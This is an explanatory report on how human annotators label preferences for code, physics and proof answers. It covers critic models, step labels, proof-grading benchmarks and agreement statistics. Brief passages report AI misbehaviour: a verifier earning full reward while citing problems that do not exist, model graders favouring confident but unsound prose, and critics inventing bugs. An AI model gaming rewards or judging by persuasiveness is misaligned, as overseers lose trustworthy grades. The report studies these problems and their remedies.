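### Critiques written by a language model

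Another way to find more errors is to give annotators a list of possible bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write such lists. Contractors first planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the buggy code. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which it then used to train CriticGPT.

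In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside the folder /safedir. The function checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT flagged that this check would also accept files in other folders whose names begin with "safedir", such as /safedir-private. An annotator who tested only a file inside /safedir and one in an unrelated folder would have missed the bug.

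Without help, contractors took about 50 minutes to review each answer. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. Even so, the models caught substantially more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

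The models also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than people did. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they found about as many problems as the model alone but reported fewer false ones. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so a bug that the model missed was likely to go unreported.

A further test used ChatGPT training examples, mostly not about code, that one annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second annotators gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Annotators deferring to the critique could explain some of this gap.

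This study and the one by Wen and colleagues both used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so the number of bugs found and invented would differ today. McAleese and colleagues tested short, single-file pieces of code, and they didn't train a policy to see whether better reviews led to better programs.

When annotators label preferences, the safest use of a model's critique is as a source of inputs to test. If the critique says that response 1 fails on negative numbers, the annotator can run the function on −3, −1 and 2. If it returns the correct answer, −1, the annotator can ignore the warning. Objections that nobody can check by running the program, such as "this design is hard to extend", can still sway annotators towards agreeing with the critique. A project could measure how often critiques change annotators' minds by asking them to record a first choice before they see the critique.

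### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes its tests

Coding agents increasingly edit existing projects instead of writing separate programs, and each project's maintainers decide whether to accept the changes. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades fixes with tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

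The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Annotators criticized some changes for not properly fixing the problem and others for fixing it but breaking something else. Many changes had quality faults, such as wordy code or a style that didn't match the project. GPT-5's changes had more quality faults than those of the recent Claude models in the study.

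These maintainers had no access to the project's usual automated tests and style checks, though METR told them that the changes had passed a test-based grader. Their objections therefore show what an expert reader can add after the tests have passed. The tests were seldom too strict. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found an acceptable change for only one of those problems. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests from a pull request can be too strict because they were written for one specific change. An annotator should therefore check why a test failed before rejecting the code.

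METR's result doesn't mean that half of today's AI-written changes are unacceptable. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The models also had one attempt without feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults.

The 68% figure is also a reason to be cautious about yes-or-no labels, since the maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their projects had accepted. When they rated how close each change was to being ready, they put about 85% of the human changes at least 80% of the way there. Asking annotators how much work remains would separate a change with one awkward variable name from a change that fixes the wrong problem. The gap between AI and human changes was about the same in these ratings as in the yes-or-no decisions, so small matters of taste don't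 explain it.

Evidence about long changes is much more limited. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR comparison used changes of more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and the reviewers were METR's own staff. If a developer needs seven minutes to judge a short exercise, properly reviewing 500 lines spread across a project could take hours, and few preference projects could afford that for every pair.

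One alternative is to pay maintainers to write their standards down once. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects and defined what would make a change acceptable, considering correctness, style, the quality of the tests and whether the change stayed within its scope. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark grades each change with hidden tests and a rubric written by a maintainer. Each task took more than 40 hours of work, which would cost over $2,400 at $60 an hour, so a data collection project could prepare far fewer tasks this way than a reward model needs.

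A cheaper option for ordinary preference pairs is to reuse the maintainers' questions. After choosing the better change, the annotator would record whether each change fixes the problem, whether it breaks anything else and what they would have to alter before merging it.

### How to tell whether annotators ran the code

A reviewer should start with the record of what ran. The record should list each program's inputs and outputs separately, since an annotator may run one program, see it work and never try the other. Both programs should be run on the same inputs, including some that differ from the examples in the request. If the platform runs every program automatically, as BigCodeArena does, a recorded run doesn't show that anyone looked at the result.

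For web pages and games, the annotator's actions are better evidence of whether they tested the response or only glanced at it. BigCodeArena records clicks, scrolling and keystrokes with their times. One user asked for an event planner, then created a test event with a date, a time, a video link and a placeholder name. After asking for a livelier design, the same user entered a fuller description and checked that the event appeared in the list.

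The time a user spends with the running program is harder to interpret. Users spent 30 seconds or less in 72% of the 5,557 interactions that Zhuo and colleagues analysed, and more than two minutes in only 5.5%. Half a minute is long enough to see that a page is blank, but not to test a booking system. A fixed minimum would encourage annotators to leave the window open without testing anything, so a reviewer should compare the times of several annotators on the same pair.

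Reviewers can then use the written reason to confirm the record. A good reason names an input and what the program did with it, so reviewers can rerun a sample to check the stated results. If an annotator reports an output that the program never produces, they may have guessed it from the code or copied it from a language model.

Control items can directly test whether annotators run the code if the worse program looks better on the page, as in the median pair. Suppose annotators who run the code get 95% of such pairs right and those who only read it get 40% right. With five of these pairs hidden in each person's work, someone who only reads the code has a 68% chance of getting at least three wrong, compared with about 0.1% for someone who runs it. The worse programs should fail in different ways, because an annotator who has learned to try a list of even length may still never check what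 happens when a file is missing.

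## How annotators judge a mathematics or science response

An annotator can run a program but has to read a proof or an explanation. Comparing the final answer with a known one is quick, but it misses a lot of faulty reasoning. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), expert judges read the working behind correct final answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar scores on final answers alone, but when the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini's score fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem.

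### Checking a short physics answer

Suppose a user asks how fast a stone hits the ground after falling 20 metres from rest. Response 1 divides the height by the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s², and gets a falling time of 2.04 seconds. It multiplies this by 9.8 and gives the speed as 20 m/s. Response 2 uses the formula v² = 2gh, notes that this ignores air resistance, and gets 19.8 m/s. It adds that on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth as strong, the stone would land at a sixth of the speed.

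Both speeds are right to the nearest whole number. An annotator who looks further might start with the assumptions. The formula requires constant gravity and negligible air resistance, which is reasonable to assume for a stone but not for a feather.

The annotator then checks the derivation. A stone falling from rest covers a distance of ½gt², so the time is √(2h/g), or 2.02 seconds. Response 1 used h/g instead. An annotator who has forgotten the formula can still catch the mistake from the units, because metres divided by metres per second squared gives seconds squared rather than seconds.

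Trying another height shows how serious the mistake is. For a fall of 45 metres, response 1's method gives 45 m/s, but the correct speed is 29.7 m/s. The method returns the height as the speed, which is right only for heights near 19.6 metres.

Response 2's remark about the Moon reads well but is also wrong. A quick search gives lunar gravity as 1.62 m/s², and the same formula then gives 8.0 m/s, about 40% of the speed on Earth. This error is in an aside, whereas response 1's error is in the method the user would learn from, so response 2 is better. An annotator who noticed only the mistake about the Moon would probably choose response 1.

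Under Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3-Preference rules, annotators may search the web but not use language models, and may consult only sources that are free to read. Such sources are enough to check textbook physics, but a claim about a recent experiment may depend on a journal article behind a paywall. Annotators also tick boxes for particular faults, including incorrect information, missing information and facts that were out of date by July 2024. If a question rests on a false premise or has no definite answer, they should generally prefer the response that points this out. For example, if a user asks why heavy objects fall faster in a vacuum, annotators should prefer a short answer saying that they don't to a fluent explanation of the supposed effect.

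### Labelling each step

Annotators can judge a solution one step at a time instead of as a whole. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes PRM800K, an early and influential set of such labels from OpenAI. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems, with one step per line, for annotators to label. They marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They stopped at the first negative step. Annotators knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, because the team didn't want to bias them towards one method.

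To avoid paying people to find obvious errors, the team generated many solutions per problem in each of ten rounds and ranked them with its best current reward model. Annotators mostly received the highest-ranked solutions with a wrong final answer, since each contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed. Only 13.2% of the solutions from these rounds ended correctly, but 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. The team had first asked annotators to label several possible next steps at each point, but dropped this method because the alternatives were repetitive and annotators spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions.

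To join the main phase, annotators had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Each round then included 10 to 20 more problems with known labels, and the team removed annotators whose work had become too poor. The final training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

A model trained on step labels is called a process reward model. OpenAI used one to choose among many solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, and 78.2% of the chosen solutions had the right final answer. A reward model trained on final answers did only slightly better than choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of annotators to label them. Step labels gave better results than whole-answer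 labels at every dataset size. Whole-answer labels from the large model also worked better than labels from an answer key, probably because grading by the key marked solutions correct even when they reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

The same experiments suggest that choosing convincing wrong solutions makes each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing solutions at random. However, Lightman and colleagues never used the reward model to train a policy. An earlier study of school mathematics had also found that step labels and final-answer labels gave similar results. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to their much larger set of step labels. Their model also did better on recent physics and chemistry exams, so the benefit extended beyond mathematics.

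### One wrong step in five

A model has to find the area of a rectangle whose perimeter is 36 cm and whose length is 3 cm more than twice its width. The correct answer is 65 cm². The model's solution goes wrong at step 3, where it multiplies only part of the bracket by 2.

Annotators can treat the steps after an error in several ways. Under the PRM800K rule, they stop labelling at the error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce test of step-by-step checking, counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong. Many teachers penalise only the original mistake.

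| Step | PRM800K rule | Hard2Verify rule | Only the original mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Call the width w, so the length is 2w + 3 | Positive | Correct | Correct |
| 2. The perimeter gives 2(w + 2w + 3) = 36 | Positive | Correct | Correct |
| 3. Expanding gives 6w + 3 = 36 | Negative | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4. So w = 5.5 | No label | Wrong | Correct |
| 5. The length is 14, so the area is 77 cm² | No label | Wrong | Correct |

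A whole-answer label marks the solution as wrong without showing where the error is. The reward model needs many solutions to learn which kinds of step cause failures, and until then it may give lower scores to the sound setup in steps 1 and 2. A preference label comparing this solution with a correct one has the same limitation. If the correct solution is also longer, the model may learn to prefer longer solutions.

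Step labels locate the mistake. Suppose a process reward model initially gives the five steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95 of being correct. OpenAI's method scores the solution by multiplying these probabilities, which gives 0.72. If training lowers the probability for step 3 to 0.10 and leaves the rest unchanged, the score falls to 0.08. The model has also learned that steps 1 and 2 are sound, which will help it score other solutions that start the same way.

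Each rule for labeling the later steps has a drawback. The PRM800K rule provides no information about steps 4 and 5. The Hard2Verify rule suits proofs, which fail if any part fails, but it labels step 4 as wrong even though 5.5 is the correct solution to the equation in step 3. A model that uses only that step as input would learn to treat correct algebra as wrong.

An annotator who stops at the first error can also miss a more serious one. If step 1 had contained a harmless slip in notation, a strict annotator might have stopped there and never reached the faulty expansion. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts read each proof to the end and distinguish fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. This takes longer, but a reward model trained on such labels can learn that a misprint is less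 serious than a gap in the logic.

### Grading whole proofs

Scales for whole proofs differ mainly in how they treat incomplete work. Judges for the Open Proof Corpus marked each proof correct or incorrect, following written limits on how much it could leave out. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, added a middle grade for sound proofs with small errors or missing details. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's IMO-GradingBench, which uses the 0 to 7 points of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses six grades, including 0.9 for flawed exposition and 0.25 for a fundamental failure of logic.

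| Project | Scale | Graders | Amount graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus | Correct or incorrect | 13 people who had competed at the IMO or reached the last stage of national selection | 5,062 proofs |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Mathematical experts | A sample of proofs for 17,503 contest problems |
| IMO-GradingBench | 0 to 7, grouped into four categories | Mathematical experts | 1,000 proofs |
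| Hard2Verify | Each step correct or incorrect | Mathematicians, most with advanced graduate education | 1,860 steps in 200 solutions |
| AdvancedMathBench | Valid or invalid, with errors located | Experts with PhD-level training | 888 proofs for testing and about 2,000 labels for training |
| QEDBench | Six grades from 0 to 1 | 48 people with PhD-level coursework or a PhD | More than 1,300 proofs |

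A finer scale separates more pairs for preference labels. The Open Proof Corpus marks two flawed proofs both as incorrect, but one might earn 6 points at the olympiad and the other 1.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the Open Proof Corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If judges err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because two judges who overlook the same subtle error still agree. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge missed an error, so clearer instructions couldn't have prevented them. Judges could decline to grade a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted to follow.

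Partway through the project, the judges began to receive a list of possible problems in each proof. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the lists, with instructions not to include a verdict. The judges reported that the lists helped them find errors faster and more accurately. Their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts didn't change significantly, which suggests that the lists did not make them defer to the model.

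Dekoninck and colleagues used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model as a grader. Its accuracy on 292 held-out proofs rose from 70.7% to 83.8%, or 88.1% with a majority vote over five attempts. GPT-5 reached 90.8% with the same voting. A grader that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, since most of these proofs were wrong. The test proofs came from the same mix of contests and models as the training data. On other proofs, the trained grader did less well, though still better than before training.

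Labelling each step of a difficult proof takes far longer. The Hard2Verify annotators spent more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, on 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours each. At the $60 an hour assumed for the sample budget, that is $150 per solution. The annotators could refer to official solutions and first practised on three examples with the researchers.

In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but established it for only one input. The annotators rejected the step because an equation that holds at one point doesn't have to hold everywhere. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a language model used as a checker, accepted it. Weaker models accepted nearly every step. GPT-5 had an average accuracy of 86.5% on correct and incorrect steps. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model that had led an earlier, easier benchmark scored 55.8%, when guessing would give 50%.

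A model's average grades can also track human averages closely even when it misgrades many individual proofs. Google DeepMind built an automatic grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave it a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. On the harder problems, the average grade it gave each of 14 models' proofs had a correlation of 0.93 with the average human grade. But on IMO-GradingBench, where models grade individual proofs without a reference solution or guidelines, the most accurate model put only 54.0% of proofs in the correct category out of four.

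Averaging over 30 problems had cancelled out many of the automatic grader's mistakes. A preference label depends on the grades of two particular proofs, so the lower figure better indicates how good model-written labels would be without references. Even with guidelines, the automatic grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors or marked down correct proofs that used an unusual method.

Writing a marking scheme for each problem also takes expert time. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a language model wrote the schemes instead, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. The rest could have misled graders, so someone should check each scheme before use.

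### Grading the reasons for a grade

A generative reward model trained only on verdicts isn't penalized for giving wrong reasons. Shao and colleagues encountered this with their first verifier, which lists a proof's problems and then scores the proof. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, so it could get the full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if the problems it listed didn't exist.

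The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's written analyses too, using the same scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. It used these grades to train a second model, which checks whether the problems an analysis identifies are real and justify the verifier's score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the second model's grade raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's scores less accurate. These quality figures also come from the second model, so they may partly reflect that the verifier learned to write analyses that this model grades highly.

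Checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, and the team used this to reduce human work. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many analyses, and the second model checked those that reported problems. If enough analyses agreed on the lowest score and passed the check, the proof got that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, the proof got full marks. The team discarded uncertain proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human ones. The team reports that the automatic labels matched expert judgements well in quality checks.

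The policy trained with this verifier solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. Experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. They required a lot of computation, with up to 16 rounds of revising dozens of proofs per problem.

AdvancedMathBench shows how much a model's score for grading harder mathematics depends on whether its reasons are checked. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for reasons that matched the experts' analysis. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Ordinary proofs would be easier to grade, because Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which a model gave inconsistent verdicts. Stronger models have since come out.

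The team trained a verifier on the roughly 2,000 expert labels. Most of the proofs sent to experts were wrong, which could have taught the verifier to reject too many. To prevent this, the team used the experts' corrections to repair about 1,200 proofs and added them as valid examples. The verifier checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds no fatal fault in any check. It scored 82.1 out of 100 on held-out proofs, well ahead of GPT-5.5, though the score is based only on its verdicts. A few thousand detailed labels can therefore be enough to outperform a much larger general model.

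### Where model graders are too generous

QEDBench took more than 1,000 hours of expert time, roughly 45 minutes per proof. Gonzalez and colleagues assigned experts only to fields in which they had published. Two experts graded each proof independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Experts had to give full credit to any complete proof, even if its method differed from the reference solution.

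The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 higher than the experts' on the 0-to-1 scale, sometimes because it rewarded persuasive writing that lacked sound logic. Using such models to label pairs could teach a reward model to prefer confident prose.

Model graders can also be too strict. *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on statements from recent research papers, found that its model judge tended to reject proofs for imprecise details that mathematicians would overlook. Even so, when mathematicians reviewed 44 of the proofs it had accepted, they confirmed only 67% to 83%, depending on the model that wrote them. This small sample suggests that acceptance by one model is weak evidence that a research-level proof is correct.

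Newer projects try to use experts only for checks. *ProofVerifier* (2026) combined agreement among several language models with human audits, which cut annotation work by a factor of more than 12. *LeanPRM* (2026) obtained 152,005 step labels from the proof checker Lean without annotators. With the same starting model and number of training updates, a verifier trained on these labels beat one trained on PRM800K on four of five benchmarks, including Hard2Verify by 9.7 points. This result weakens the case for paying people to label routine steps by hand, but it doesn't show that Lean's labels are better than human labels on the same proofs, because PRM800K's labels come from problems with short final answers.

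### Researchers' votes on answers from the literature

Many science questions have neither a proof nor a short answer. For example, a good reply to a question about the current obstacles to studying large RNA molecules has to select and explain the right papers. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a website where researchers compare two such replies. The site retrieves up to 30 relevant passages from papers, and two anonymous models use them to write answers with citations. The site then removes most formatting so that bold type and bullet points don't influence the vote.

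The first phase involved 102 researchers in natural science, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and attended an hour of training. The project has collected 20,832 votes, including 1,746 ties and 587 votes that both answers were bad.

To measure consistency, the team had a second expert with a similar background judge 400 of the pairs. The two experts agreed 82% of the time, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare. When the original voters judged pairs again after at least two weeks, they repeated their choice 94% of the time. Individual researchers therefore have stable preferences, and many of the disagreements between them probably reflect different priorities rather than careless voting.

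Votes from the wider public were less certain to be right. Three of the authors reviewed 150 of them and couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject. They considered 9% of the other 133 wrong and 17% debatable.

Language models predicted the researchers' choices poorly. On 2,000 pairs without ties, the best judge, o3, agreed with the human vote 65.1% of the time and GPT-5 agreed 63.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 82% agreement between experts comes from a different sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these models did not account for something researchers value. Both models date from 2025, and current models may do better.

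Researchers also differed from other users in how they judged citations. In Search Arena, a similar site for general questions, people preferred answers with more citations, whether or not the citations supported the text. The researchers voting in SciArena gave little weight to the number of citations. They tended to prefer answers whose citations supported the claims and to reject those with irrelevant or contradictory citations. A language model labelled which citations were supportive, so this finding depends on the accuracy of those labels.

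Zhao and colleagues examined 100 weak answers and found that common faults included claims that conflicted with the cited papers and technical terms used in the wrong sense. Readers can easily miss such errors if they trust the citation or only partly understand the term. Even when two experts agree, both may have relied on an answer's summary of a paper. To make annotators' preferences usable as training data for factual accuracy, a project could have annotators open the source for each answer's main claim and record whether it supports the claim.

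### After a proof checker accepts the proof

A proof checker can replace the annotator who follows each step, but someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. *Discover and Prove* (2026) describes three recurring mismatches in existing benchmarks, which the rectangle problem can illustrate. The formal statement might include the answer, requiring a proof that the area is 65 cm² when the user wanted to find the area. It might require less than the original, such as a proof that 65 cm² is one possible area, without ruling out others. Or it might add an assumption that makes the proof easier, such as a width of 5 cm.

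Comparing a formal theorem with the original can require as much expertise as grading the proof. For *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, five experts with PhD-level backgrounds made this comparison, even though Lean had to accept every proof. They also checked that supporting statements kept their intended meaning and that no proof used a command that lets Lean skip the work. A second expert then reviewed each finished proof.

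In science, someone also has to judge whether the mathematics describes the situation. A checker could verify every step in calculating a falling feather's speed from v² = 2gh, but a person, or a model that can apply some physics, would have to identify that the equation ignores air resistance, which matters for a feather.

Annotators also have to judge whether an explanation suits the person who asked. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, an answer is unclear if an average adult would find it very hard to follow and a simpler one was possible, and a basic explanation is incomplete if the user asked for a PhD-level answer. If a student asks why there are infinitely many primes, a short argument in plain words may therefore be better than a page of verified Lean code, even though both are correct.

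## Combining labels and measuring agreement

Several annotators usually judge the same response pair, and they often disagree. The Bradley-Terry loss needs one preferred response per pair, so most projects either combine the labels into one or drop the pair. The rule they choose can determine whether the label from an annotator who found a bug affects the reward model.

### From several labels to one

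HelpSteer3-Preference records each choice as a number from −3 (response 1 much better) to +3 (response 2 much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues combine these numbers as follows:

1. Three to five annotators label the pair independently.
2. If any of them chose "neither response is valid", the team removes the pair.
3. The team keeps the three labels that are closest together and drops the others.
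4. If those three span more than two points, the team discards the pair.
5. Otherwise it averages the three and rounds to the nearest whole number.
6. Pairs that come out at 0 count as ties. They stay in the public dataset, but the team doesn't train reward models on them.

| Labels | Labels kept | Span | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +1, −1, −2 | +2, +2, +1 | 1 | 1.67 | +2, response 2 better |
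| +1, +1, −1 | All three | 2 | 0.33 | 0, a tie |
| −2, +1, +3 | All three | 5 | Not calculated | Discarded |

In the first row, the procedure discards both dissenting labels. The average of all five labels is 0.4, which would round to a tie, but the procedure produces a clear preference for response 2. Suppose these labels are for the pair of median programs, in which response 2 has helpful comments but fails on lists of even length. If the three annotators who agreed had only read the code and the two dissenters had run it, the final label would favour the faulty program despite the dissent of everyone who tested it.

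Dropping outliers makes sense when mistakes are rare and scattered. For example, it keeps an annotator who mixes up the two responses from pulling the average the wrong way. But it treats the only annotator who tried the right input the same way. In the third row, if the −2 came from the one annotator who ran the code, discarding the pair at least keeps a wrong label out of training.

The procedure never discards a pair with five valid labels, because at least three of the five must favour the same response, and three labels on the same side of zero differ by at most two points. It can discard only pairs with three or four labels. Collecting more labels therefore helps disputed pairs pass, even though it should expose more disagreement.

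Outside researchers can't check how often dissenting annotators were right, because NVIDIA's dataset card lists individual preferences from at most three annotators per pair. A project can avoid this problem by storing every label with its written reason. If a dissenter names an input that breaks one of the programs, a reviewer can run the program on that input before anyone drops the label.

### What weighted kappa measures

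The simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. It ignores agreement by chance, and it treats +2 against +3 as seriously as −3 against +3. Weighted kappa corrects both faults. In the quadratic version that the HelpSteer projects use,

κ = 1 − (average squared difference on the same pair) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

To get the chance figure, compare every label from one annotator with every label from the other, regardless of which pair it belongs to. Kappa is 1 if the labels are identical and 0 if the annotators agree no better than chance. Here is an example with four response pairs:

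| Pair | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +2 | 1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| D | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The average squared difference is 1.25. Across all 16 combinations of labels it is 8.75, so kappa is 1 − 1.25/8.75, or 0.86. The two annotators chose opposite winners on pair C, but this barely lowers kappa because both preferences were slight. If annotator 2 had given pair D +3 instead of −3, kappa would have fallen to −0.17. A high kappa therefore means that large conflicts are rare, but annotators may still often disagree about which response is slightly better.

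Wang and colleagues report high values for every subset of HelpSteer3-Preference, which they attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering. They had measured the effect of filtering separately in HelpSteer2-Preference:

| Labels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference, before filtering | 0.489 |
| The same, after dropping outliers and discarding disputed pairs | 0.843 |
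| The same, without ties | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference General, after filtering | 0.896 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference STEM, after filtering | 0.894 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference Code, after filtering | 0.897 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference Multilingual, after filtering | 0.857 |

In HelpSteer2-Preference, filtering raised kappa from moderate to strong without changing any annotator's judgement. Wang and colleagues discarded 10% of the pairs for disagreement, and 22% came out as ties. *Diverging Preferences* reports even lower unfiltered agreement on other general data, at 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings.

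Even random labels would show high agreement after this kind of filtering. If three people each picked one of the six numbers at random, 60 of the 216 possible combinations would span no more than two points, and kappa calculated on those 60 alone would be about 0.83. The share of pairs discarded, rather than the filtered kappa, shows clearly that the HelpSteer annotators were not guessing, since random labels would have lost 72% of the pairs instead of 10%.

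The nearly equal values for Code, STEM and General therefore show that the three most similar labels are about equally similar in each subset, not that programmers agree with one another as often as general annotators do. The lower Multilingual value is also hard to interpret, because Multilingual annotators chose slight preferences more often, which lowers the disagreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. A rough calculation from the reported spread of preferences suggests that labels on the same pair differed about as much in Multilingual as in General.

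### When a majority is more accurate than one person

If three annotators are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Each annotator is right | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% of the time | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

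Majority voting helps only if individual annotators are right more than half the time. Annotators who average 80% accuracy across a dataset can still be mostly wrong on some pairs, such as those where a tidy program has a bug that the obvious inputs don't trigger. Adding annotators makes the majority label for those pairs more likely to be wrong.

Weak annotators can also outvote a strong one. Suppose an annotator who runs both programs in a pair judges it correctly 95% of the time, and one who only reads them judges it correctly 40% of the time. A majority vote of one annotator who runs the programs and two who only read them would be right only 62% of the time, and would cost three times as much as using just the annotator who runs them.

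The formula also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose annotators are each right 80% of the time, but half of their errors come from the same 10% of pairs, which everyone gets wrong. A majority of three is then right about 87% of the time instead of 89.6%, and adding more annotators can't raise it above 90%. Shared mistakes also raise kappa, because people who make the same error agree. Annotators are likely to share mistakes if they try the same easy inputs, trained on the same examples or consult the same chatbot.

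### Separating mistakes from taste

Voting also assumes that one answer is right. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, the Darmstadt study, shows how much experts disagree when neither program is wrong. Its 73 annotators compared 2,944 pairs of Python programs, with three annotators per pair. The programs in each pair differed mainly in comments, modularity (how far the code is split into functions), computational complexity or readability. Annotators rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option.

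The study measured disagreement as the average distance between two annotators' ratings of the same pair:

| What differed between the programs | Pairs | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | 442 | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 2,944 | 1.74 |

Two people choosing at random among the six points, with each point equally likely, would differ by 1.94 points on average. The experts differed by only slightly less than this overall, and by no less when they rated code comments. Their disagreement may come from different tastes rather than carelessness, since one programmer may always want more comments and another always fewer. But when tastes differ like this, the majority preference for a pair may depend mostly on which three people judged it. This is a problem for HelpSteer3-Preference, whose guidelines ask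 Code annotators to assess whether a program has enough comments.

One pair concerned the knapsack problem, in which a program picks the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. An expert slightly preferred the faster program because the slower one would be impractical with many items. GPT-5-mini strongly preferred the slower one because it listed the chosen items as well as their total value, while the faster one gave only the value. The task description required both, so the model's reason concerned correctness rather than taste. A dataset built to isolate taste can still contain pairs in which one program doesn't fully do the task.

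The Darmstadt study then had five language models rate the same pairs. The distribution of GPT-5's ratings was by far the closest to the experts', with a divergence of 0.12 (0 would be identical), against 0.28 for the next best model. On individual pairs, however, its ratings were 1.85 points from the experts' average, the second-largest distance of the five. Matching the distribution is a weak test, because randomly shuffling the experts' ratings among the pairs would match it perfectly.

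The models' distances are not directly comparable with the experts' 1.74, because the models are compared with an average rating and the experts with each other. An average lies between the ratings that produced it, so the distance to it tends to be smaller. GPT-5, at 1.85, is therefore further behind the experts than the difference between 1.85 and 1.74 suggests, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's 1.25 doesn't show that the model agrees with experts better than they agree with each other.

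In general conversation, too, taste explains more disagreement than error does. *Diverging Preferences* examined samples of disputed pairs and found that errors in a response contributed to 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Differences in length contributed to 38% and 44%, and unclear requests to about a fifth in each dataset. A dispute could have several causes. The share due to errors may be higher for code, where a bug can be serious and easy to miss, but nobody has published the same breakdown there.

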